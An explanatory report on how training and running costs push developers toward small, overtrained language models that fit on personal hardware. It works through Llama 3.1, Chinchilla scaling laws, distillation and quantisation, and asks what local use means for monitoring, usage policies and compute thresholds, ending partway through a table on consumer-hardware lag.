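# Cheap Small AI Models: How Running Costs Shape Model Size, and What That Means for Oversight

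## Training cost, running cost and who can see a model in use

A developer pays to train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, and after that somebody pays each time it produces text. Smaller models cost less to run, so developers who expect heavy use have a reason to build them, and some of these models fit on a laptop or a phone. But much of today's oversight depends on the company that operates the model, whose staff can search logs, block requests and close accounts. How much of that oversight would remain if a large share of use moved to people's own machines?

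Llama 3.1 8B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example. On the download page, *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta asks visitors for contact details and for agreement to a policy that bans malware, fraud, spam and many other uses. Visitors can then run the model on their own computers with a few lines of code. If they break the policy there, Meta has no logs to search and no account to close. The model is old by the standards of late 2026, but Meta published enough figures to work through the costs of both it and a larger version, Llama 3.1 70B.

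### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. The model's size, N, is the number of parameters. The smaller Llama has 8 billion and the larger one has 70 billion. Both are open-weight models, meaning their developer lets anyone download the parameters.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. Other models divide text differently, so the same text can come to a different number of tokens, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models*. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training, counting repeated passages each time they appear. For both Llamas, D is about 15 trillion.

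A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. Here the term refers to the total number of operations, not the number per second. Meta trained the Llama models on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has a peak rate close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission.

### The two cost formulas

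Two approximations cover most of what follows:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- Compute to run the model ≈ 2 × N for each token

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives the numbers 6 and 2 by counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous stage and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N in total. To improve the parameters during training, the software also calculates how the model's error depends on each parameter, which takes another 2N operations. It then takes 2N more to calculate how the error depends on the numbers from earlier stages, so that those stages can be corrected too. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

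| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 8 billion | 70 billion | 8.75 |
| Training tokens (D) | about 15 trillion | about 15 trillion | 1 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.75 |
| Chip time for training, from Meta | 1.46 million hours | 7.0 million hours | 4.8 |
| Compute per token in use (2N) | 16 billion FLOP | 140 billion FLOP | 8.75 |

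The training formula gives results close to those of more careful counts. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model with the same N and D as the larger Llama, gives a training total of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7% above the formula's result. Erben and colleagues found a gap of about 6% for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

Chip time follows the formula less closely. Meta's hours imply that each chip averaged roughly 140 trillion operations a second on the 8B model and 250 trillion on the 70B. Either the smaller model used its chips less efficiently, or the hours include work outside the formula. Chips are also idle for part of the time while data arrives from memory, so a ratio of FLOP is only a rough guide to a ratio of bills. A successor to the Swiss model allows a cleaner comparison, since its developers trained both sizes on the same type of chip. *Apertus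 1.5* (2026) reports that each chip processed 4,900 to 5,500 tokens a second when training the 8B version and 430 to 710 when training the 70B. The smaller model was therefore seven to thirteen times as fast, a range that includes the formula's 8.75. These are training speeds, but they support the claim that the cost of a token rises roughly in line with N.

The formulas leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model estimates that attention takes as much computation as everything else combined once the text is eight times as long, in tokens, as the model's internal width. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 33,000 tokens, the length of a long report or a short book.

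The other exception is mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. For these models, N in the formulas should count only the active parameters, but the machine must still hold all the parameters in memory, as van Duijn and colleagues note. Such a model can be cheap to run in a data centre but far too big for a laptop. Memory is the tighter limit on personal hardware in any case. At the common two bytes per parameter, the 8B Llama takes 16 gigabytes and the 70B takes 140, although quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, shrinks both.

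### Paying once and paying every time

A developer pays for training once, however much the model is used, while the running cost grows with every token the model processes, including those in the user's prompt. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives a model's lifetime compute as 6ND for training plus 2N for each token it processes in use, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

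Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so running a model takes as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For either Llama model, that is 45 trillion tokens, which would take more than twelve years at ten billion tokens a day, or 45 days at a trillion a day. The saving from using a smaller model matters well before then. Each trillion tokens processed by the 8B model instead of the 70B saves 1.24 × 10²³ FLOP, so after about six trillion tokens the saving exceeds all the compute Meta used to train the 8B model.

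Running cost does not depend on D, the number of training tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the figure for the 8B Llama. The two models use about the same compute per token to run. Developers can therefore improve a model with extra training data without raising its running cost. They do this when they overtrain small models, which means using far more data than is efficient for training alone. In one of Sardana and colleagues' examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects two trillion tokens of use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on enough data to match the larger one cuts the total compute for training and use by 17%.

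The two Llama models are not matched in that sense. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult exam questions, Meta reports 48.3% for the chat version of the 8B model and 66.4% for the 70B. A developer who picks the smaller model gives up some performance, but the user can recover part of it by having the model try several times and keeping a good answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts the compute for k attempts as 2Nk, where N is the number of parameters. By that measure, eight attempts by the 8B model use slightly less compute than one by the 70B.

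### Four ways to run a model

Who pays the running cost, and who is in a position to watch, depends on where the model runs. Four arrangements cover most cases.

- A closed model on its developer's servers. The developer keeps the parameters to itself, and every prompt travels to machines it controls. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their leading models this way.
- An open-weight model on another company's servers. A cloud company downloads the parameters and sells access. The host can log requests and cut off a customer, while the developer learns only what the host chooses to share. A customer whom one host turns away can try another.
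- A vendor-managed on-device model. A browser or phone maker installs a small model on the user's device, updates it and decides what software may use it. Prompts may never leave the device, so the vendor may not see them, but it still controls the software around the model.
- A user-run model. The user downloads an open-weight model to hardware the user controls, chooses the version, can retrain it and can disconnect the machine from the internet. Meta's licence lets people modify Llama 3.1 and pass copies on, so a user need not have got the file from Meta at all.

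A model's size alone does not determine which of these applies, because the same Llama 3.1 8B file can run on a cloud company's servers or on a student's laptop.

### Three oversight tools

Monitoring means recording or inspecting who sends requests, how much they use the model and what they ask for. It requires requests to pass through a machine or program that the monitoring party controls. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them, including token metering, account identification and output filters. The ratings are based on evidence from large commercial providers, and Ansari treats local use as a gap in their coverage.

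A usage policy sets rules, in terms of service or a licence, for what people may do with a model. To enforce it, someone has to notice a breach and be able to penalise the person responsible. A company that runs the model on its own servers can close that person's account. For downloaded copies of Llama, Meta provides an email address for reporting violations and can terminate the user's licence, which requires the user to delete the model. Meta can't easily check whether the user has done so.

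A training-compute threshold is a legal limit, measured in FLOP, above which duties apply to a model or its developer. For it to work, outsiders must be able to verify the training total, and that total must have a reasonably stable relation to what the model can do. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate the total before training begins, from the planned N and D. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP as part of the test for a general-purpose model. Under the EU's AI Act, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and with them possible systemic risk. Both Llamas in the worked example fall between the two thresholds.

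### The chain from running costs to weaker oversight

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, argues that market pressure is making models smaller and more capable, that models under 30 billion parameters increasingly run on consumer devices, and that rules focused on large amounts of compute do not cover them. In terms of running costs, the argument has four steps, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

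1. Running costs favour small models. The arithmetic supports this for each token, but it affects a developer's choice only if the developer pays the running cost or has customers who care about it. When people run a model at home, they pay for the tokens and the developer pays only for training. A developer with high running costs could also turn to a mixture-of-experts model, which cuts compute per token without producing anything that fits on a laptop.

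2. Small models are capable enough to matter. This depends on the task, and on how well methods such as distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) carry abilities over. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that the lead of the largest models will shrink, because each further increase in scale buys less improvement. That is a forecast from a theoretical model. Puri, who estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of fraud and disinformation, concedes that nobody has fully shown that models under 30 billion parameters can carry them out.

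3. People run them locally. Someone has to publish the parameters first, or install the model on the device, and users then need a reason to prefer their own hardware. Cost may pull the other way here. The low compute per token that makes a small model practical on a laptop also makes it cheap for a cloud company to serve.

4. Local use escapes oversight. The answer may differ by tool. A model on a laptop can be out of reach of its developer's monitoring while the licence still binds the user in law. A training-compute threshold applies wherever the model runs, and a small model avoids it only if its training used little enough compute. Nor is small size the only way out of a developer's sight: Meta also published the parameters of its 405-billion-parameter Llama, which anyone with enough rented servers can run without Meta seeing a single prompt.

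## Why heavy use favours small models trained on more data

Running costs push developers towards small models, which is the first step in the chain. The two cost formulas show that a small model uses less compute per token, but not how good it can become with extra training, or how much it must be used before the compute saved exceeds the compute spent on that training. Researchers estimate both with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

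### The Chinchilla formula

Scaling laws usually predict a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. For example, a loss of 1.95 means a typical probability of about one in seven.

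In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on size. Given ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

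L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by 18%.

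Suppose a developer has a fixed training budget of 6ND. Making the model 1% larger then means using 1% less data. The larger model cuts the second term of the loss, A/N^α, by α percent, and the smaller dataset raises the third, B/D^β, by β percent. The loss is lowest when these two changes cancel out, so that α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. A model that meets this condition is compute-optimal. Since α and β are close, N and D should grow at similar rates as budgets grow. The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter.

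Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. It also cost about a quarter as much to run, so this first move towards smaller models lowered running costs without raising training costs.

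The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the published constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which fits neither Chinchilla nor the other two methods in the original paper. The team, at the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. The original software stopped searching for the best fit too early, as the original team confirmed, and the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The refit gives an optimum of about 20, though its constants are still uncertain. For example, B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla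 Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that the advice holds under various changes to the analysis.

### Adding the cost of use

A compute-optimal model is the cheapest to train for its quality, which need not make it the cheapest to train and then run. Sardana and colleagues therefore fix the quality, as a target loss, and look for the N and D that minimise

6ND + 2N × T

where T is the number of tokens the model will process in use. They solve this numerically. When T is small, little changes. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model, and expects 100 billion tokens of use, should train a 6-billion-parameter model on 1.18 times the data. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and ten trillion tokens of use, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, and it cuts total compute by 28%.

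This relies on the Chinchilla formula far outside the range where Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it, which was mostly below 100 tokens per parameter. In the formula, more data always lowers loss. Others had suspected that below some critical size, no amount of data would let a model catch up with larger ones. To check, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. The larger models' loss was still falling at the highest ratios tried, which were 1,000 or less. Scores on a broad set of tests rose as loss fell.

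But when Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to their shorter training runs, it overestimated how much longer runs would help. Including the longer runs flattened the curves, but no version of the fit matched the 150-million-parameter model well. Later work suggests that the error comes partly from the formula's shape. *Skaling* (2026) changes how the size and data terms combine. On one large set of training runs, this cut the prediction error by about two-thirds for larger models and by more than half for longer training, though it helped little when both grew at once. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to their own models and found that the larger of the two penalties, for limited size or limited data, mostly determines the loss. An overtrained model has few parameters relative to its data,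 so on this account extra data helps it less than simply adding the two terms would predict.

### A worked example: the 8B Llama

Llama 3 8B (2024) is the same size as the Llama 3.1 model discussed earlier, and Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens. How large would a compute-optimal model need to be to match it?

With the published constants, the size term for 8 billion parameters is 0.175 and the data term for 15 trillion tokens is 0.084. They add up to 0.259, and adding E gives a loss of 1.95. A compute-optimal model with the same loss has the same total, but the optimum requires a size term of 0.117 and a data term of 0.142. These correspond to 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens.

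Training that larger model takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of the 7.2 × 10²³ that the 8B model took, so the small model needed an extra 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. In use, the small model saves 2 × (26 − 8) billion, or 36 billion, FLOP per token, which makes up for the extra training after about ten trillion tokens. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day would reach that point in ten days, and one that handles ten billion a day would need almost three years.

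The same steps with other versions of the constants give quite different models:

| | Published constants | Before rounding | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the matching compute-optimal model | 26 billion | 29 billion | 34 billion |
| Its training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 0.64 trillion |
| Its tokens per parameter | 89 | 56 | 19 |
| Its training compute (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
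| Training compute of the 8B model, relative to it | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 5.5 times |
| Break-even (tokens in use) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Use at which the 8B model is the cheapest choice of all | 69 trillion | 87 trillion | 190 trillion |

The break-even point barely changes even though the training penalty ranges from 2 to 5.5 times. Under the refit, the 8B model needs more extra training, but it also replaces a larger model and so saves more on each token.

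The last row answers a stricter question. At ten trillion tokens the 8B model only draws level with the compute-optimal one, and a model of intermediate size would beat both. Setting the derivative of total compute to zero, at fixed loss, shows when a given N and D are the best choice:

T = 3D × [(α × A/N^α) ÷ (β × B/D^β) − 1]

If Meta had chosen 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens purely to save compute, it would have had to expect about 69 trillion tokens of use based on the published constants, or about 190 trillion based on the refit.

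All three versions give a similar break-even point, but this is only limited reassurance because they share a formula that exaggerates the benefit of very long training. The 8B model was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, so the formula overstates its performance. Suppose it actually performs only as well as a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. It would then have needed fifteen times as much training compute as that model, and the break-even point would rise to 28 trillion tokens. The formula's constants also describe the text and model design that Hoffmann and colleagues used, which differ from Meta's.

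Inefficient use of hardware lowers the break-even point. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and with few simultaneous users the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. In their estimate of real costs, Sardana and colleagues assume that chips run at 50% of their peak rate in training and when reading a prompt, but at only 1% when generating text. They also assume requests with 70 tokens of input and 215 of output. On those figures, a token processed in use takes on average about 38 times as much chip time as its FLOP count suggests, and the break-even point falls from ten trillion tokens to about 260 billion. A busy service processes many users' requests together and keeps its chips well above 1%, so its break-even point should lie between those two figures.

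A more practical objection is that a developer must guess T before training starts. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, consider the approach impractical for this reason. They also found that one model can take 3.5 times as long to answer as another of the same size. A model's layers run one after another, so a deep, narrow model is slower than a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters. In their tests on a single chip, MiniCPM-1B took longer to respond than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

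These corrections are large, and they don't all point the same way. If a model will process hundreds of trillions of tokens, the 20-to-1 rule gives the cheapest result under few, if any, plausible assumptions. Whether it does so for a model that will process only a few hundred billion tokens depends on the hardware.

### When the model gets several attempts

The calculation so far assumes that the model answers each request once. With repeated sampling, the model makes several attempts at each request, and every attempt adds to the running cost. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* extends the calculation to this case with its Train-to-Test scaling laws. The method has four steps.

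1. Set one budget for training and another, C_inf, for compute per token in use. Each attempt costs 2N per token, so a model gets k = C_inf/2N attempts. With a budget of two billion FLOP, a 37-million-parameter model gets 27 attempts and a 901-million-parameter model gets one.

2. Measure success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 10% of the time on a question has a 57% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

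3. Predict pass@k from the number of parameters, training tokens and attempts.

4. Choose the size and amount of data that give the best predicted score within both budgets.

The researchers carried out the third step in two ways. One extends the Chinchilla formula to predict the negative logarithm of pass@k, adding a term G/k^γ that shrinks as the number of attempts, k, grows. Since k = C_inf/2N, a larger model gets fewer attempts, which makes the new term larger. Extra parameters could only lower the loss in the original formula, but here they also increase this term.

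The other approach predicts accuracy directly, which requires knowing how success rates vary across questions as well as their average. A model with a 10% chance of answering each question correctly scores 57% with eight attempts, but a model that always answers the same tenth of the questions correctly and never gets the rest stays at 10%. The researchers therefore describe the success rates with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. They predict its mean and spread from the Chinchilla loss, then average pass@k over the distribution.

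They fitted both versions to 106 saved models with 5 to 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 came from an earlier study that used conventional ratios of data to parameters, and the team trained the other 21 on far more data. As a test, they fitted both versions to the 85 models alone and predicted the performance of the other 21. The average error was 2.8% for the loss approach and 8.4% for the accuracy approach, and both sets of predictions were somewhat too optimistic. Under both approaches, the best models are much smaller and trained for much longer than under Chinchilla.

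The team then compared real models at equal budgets, with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and two billion FLOP per token in use:

| Task | Best overtrained model | Best Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
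| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Everyday causes and effects | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

The overtrained models won all eight comparisons. At this training budget, a 37-million-parameter model sees about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter.

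It is unclear how far these results apply to useful models. The largest model tested is about a ninth the size of the 8B Llama, and even the winning models scored below 2% on three of the four established tests. The scoring also favours guessing. On LAMBADA, the small model had 27 tries at the missing word, while the larger model had about two. Pass@k counts a success if any try is right, whether or not there is a way to tell which one.

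That is reasonable for some tasks. A programmer can run tests on each version of a program, and a proof checker can reject bad proofs. Someone who asks for medical advice or a summary has no such filter, and may be worse off with 27 answers, only one of them good, than with a single mediocre answer. Checking also takes compute, which the budget of 2Nk leaves out. The paper lists larger models and more realistic running costs as future work. Its result strengthens the case for small models mainly where a program can check the answers.

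### How far developers go

Developers were training small models well past the 20-to-1 rule before these papers appeared. The table uses figures from van Duijn and colleagues for models up to 2024:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
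| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 2026 | 0.3 billion | 4.1 trillion | 13,700 |

The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes the last of these, a model for phones and similar devices. Its ratio of training tokens to parameters is nearly 700 times the Chinchilla rule and exceeds 10,000, the highest ratio that Sardana and colleagues tested.

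These examples are not unusual. Huang and colleagues collected figures for 257 models whose developers disclose both parameter count and training tokens. The median is about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below one billion parameters, 1,040 for those between one and ten billion, and 210 for those between ten and 100 billion.

Sardana and colleagues note that Meta's researchers cited cheaper use as a motive for the first LLaMA models, which is direct evidence that running costs mattered. High ratios of training tokens to parameters are weaker evidence. According to Epoch AI's data table *training tokens per parameter*, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 39 tokens per parameter and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 214. Meta used roughly 15 trillion tokens for every size, so the ratio rises simply because the model shrinks. Once a developer has prepared that much text for its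 largest model, training the 8-billion-parameter version on all of it adds only about 2% to the total compute. Developers could therefore overtrain small models heavily without having calculated how much those models would be used.

### What limits overtraining

One possible limit is that long training makes a model fragile. After the main training run, or pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a narrower set of examples, for instance to follow instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers also released copies saved during training. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on three trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on instructions, the three-trillion-token copy was up to 3% worse at following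 them and about 2% worse on science questions. It performed at the level of a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning with a fixed step size. Longer pretraining makes a model both better and easier to disturb, and past some point the harm from disturbance outweighs the improvement. This could also matter for models on personal devices, since quantisation changes the parameters slightly too. Springer and colleagues mention quantisation, but their experiments concentrate on noise and fine-tuning.

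The effect does not look like a hard limit. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to three trillion tokens, only about 430 per parameter, and they leave open whether it would appear with more training. When the Train-to-Test researchers fine-tuned their models, the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat but stayed far above 20, and the overtrained models kept their lead. After standard fine-tuning, for example, they scored 56% on SciQ, against 29% for the comparison models.

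Pretraining settings may also be part of the cause. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards the end of training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that this reduction makes a model more sensitive to later changes, so it forgets more during fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that pulling the parameters more strongly towards zero during pretraining made 1-billion-parameter models easier to fine-tune. If such remedies work at high ratios, the penalty Springer and colleagues measured may be avoidable.

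The supply of text is a firmer limit. Huang and colleagues argue that developers now run short of high-quality text before compute. A small model can reach an extreme ratio of training tokens to parameters because it has few parameters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model at Qwen3-8B's ratio would take 315 trillion tokens, almost nine times what Alibaba used for the smaller model.

Developers can repeat their best text, but each repetition teaches the model less. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with a 134-million-parameter model, four passes over the same text were worth one pass over 3.0 to 3.9 times as much fresh text. Four passes did no harm even when data was scarce. They also tested a design that feeds the model's final internal state for one token into the next token's input. It raised training compute per token by about a fifth and matched an ordinary model with up to 47% less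 distinct text. Generating a token takes about as much compute as before, so the design is another way to use more compute in training without using more when the model runs. They have tested it only on models with up to 778 million parameters. Distillation is another source of training material.

Extra training also uses up legal headroom, since rules based on training compute count every additional token.

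### Cheap to run without being small

A developer can also cut running costs with a mixture-of-experts model, which can store a lot of information in its parameters but uses only a few of its sub-networks for each token.

Using Epoch AI's figures for two such models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, the comparison with the two Llamas looks like this:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Kimi K2 (2025) |
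|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion | 670 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 8 billion | 70 billion | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens per total parameter | 1,875 | 214 | 22 | 16 |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 1,875 | 214 | 400 | 484 |
| Compute per token in use | 16 billion FLOP | 140 billion FLOP | 74 billion FLOP | 64 billion FLOP |
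| Memory at two bytes per parameter | 16 GB | 140 GB | 1,340 GB | 2,000 GB |

Kimi K2 needs less than half as much compute per token as the 70B Llama, but 14 times as much memory. Its ratio of training tokens to total parameters is close to the Chinchilla rule, but it looks heavily overtrained when measured by active parameters, which determine the running cost. Huang and colleagues put the median for mixture-of-experts models at 1,640 training tokens per active parameter, which is higher than the median for ordinary models with between one and ten billion parameters.

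This trade is attractive to a company with its own servers, because thousands of users can share one copy of the parameters and each accounts for very little of the memory. A laptop has to hold the whole model for one user, and neither of these two models would fit on one even at a quarter of the memory shown here.

Bian and colleagues observe that developers often choose the number of parameters to fit the memory of the target device, then train on as much data as they can. MNN-Pocket's developers did roughly that. They measured speed and memory use on actual devices, settled on 300 million parameters, and trained for 4.1 trillion tokens. Their reasons for putting a model on the device included lower cloud bills, privacy, quick responses and offline use.

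## How close models on personal hardware come to the strongest ones

A model as small as MNN-Pocket fits on a phone, but that matters little for oversight unless models on personal hardware can do something worth overseeing. Small models have improved partly because of overtraining. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, also helps, as does quantisation, which lets a fairly large model fit in a small amount of memory.

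### Distillation

When a model trains on ordinary text, it gets one right answer at each point, the token the writer happened to use. If the text says "She poured the coffee into a mug", training raises the probability of "mug" and lowers that of "cup", although "cup" would have been just as good. The model needs many similar sentences to learn how likely each word is.

A larger model that has already learned this can act as a teacher. At each point it gives a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 45% for "mug", 40% for "cup" and almost nothing for "lake". The smaller model, called the student, adjusts its parameters to minimise

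−Σ p × ln q

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Ordinary training uses the same formula, except that p is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all the others. The student therefore learns more from each sentence than it would from the raw text.

The teacher has to process every sentence too. By the two compute formulas, a 70-billion-parameter teacher uses 140 billion FLOP per token, while training an 8-billion-parameter student takes 48 billion. The total is almost four times the compute of ordinary training on the same text. Using a teacher can still be worthwhile when good text is scarcer than compute.

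In a simpler version, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it in the ordinary way. The developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher can be a competitor's hosted model. The teacher can produce text that is rare on the web, such as step-by-step solutions to hard problems. The developer can then throw out solutions that end in a wrong answer.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter model made this way, by training one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on text from its own, much larger R1. In figures collected by Epoch AI, the new model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Alibaba's own chat version of the same size scored 47%. The difference was smaller on MMLU-Pro, 74% against 70%. DeepSeek's model had also learned to write out long reasoning before answering, so part of the gain comes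 from using more compute on each question.

A student model learns only what the examples cover, including its teacher's mistakes as well as its skills. It also has fewer parameters to store facts in.

### Quantisation

Developers usually release parameters as 16-bit numbers. Storing them in four bits cuts the memory to a quarter:

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
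| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 550 GB |

Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 lets a 30-billion-parameter model fit on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory, when it would otherwise need a data-centre chip.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If the parameters in a block run from −0.75 to 0.75, the 16 levels are 0.1 apart, and rounding moves a parameter by at most 0.05. The scales also take up space, and many formats keep the more sensitive parameters at higher precision, so a "4-bit" model averages more than four bits per parameter. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports running a "4-bit" copy of Alibaba's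 Qwen 3.8 27B that took up 17 GB, or about five bits per parameter.

A quantised model can also run faster, because the chip reads less data from memory for each token. However, quantisation introduces rounding error, which acts like a small random change to every parameter. The resulting loss of quality is usually slight at eight bits and grows as the number of bits falls, and it may be greater in heavily overtrained models.

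Small errors can add up over a long session. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes running Qwen models in a small software company. The models sometimes invented things or got stuck in endless loops, most often when they had been quantised to fit a consumer graphics card. This is one user's experience, but most people would run this kind of quantised copy at home.

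Some recent models combine quantisation with a mixture-of-experts design and are far smaller than DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports that it runs in 18 GB of memory (*35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发*, 2026). At four bits per parameter, the chip reads about 1.5 GB for each token, compared with 13.5 GB for a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters.

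### Epoch AI's study of a single gaming card

In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*. They studied how long it takes for a model that fits on one gaming graphics card to match the best model available anywhere.

Somala and Emberson first worked out how large a model fits in a graphics card's memory, which must hold the model's parameters, a cache of the text it is working on, and the software that runs it. On Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090, a 27-billion-parameter model takes 13.6 GiB (a unit about 7% larger than a gigabyte), the cache 6.6 GiB and the software 2.0 GiB, which nearly fills the card's 22.4 GiB. They set the limit at 28 billion parameters for that card and 40 billion for its successor, the 32 GB RTX 5090.

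They then drew one line through the best small models' scores over time and another through the best scores of any model, and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
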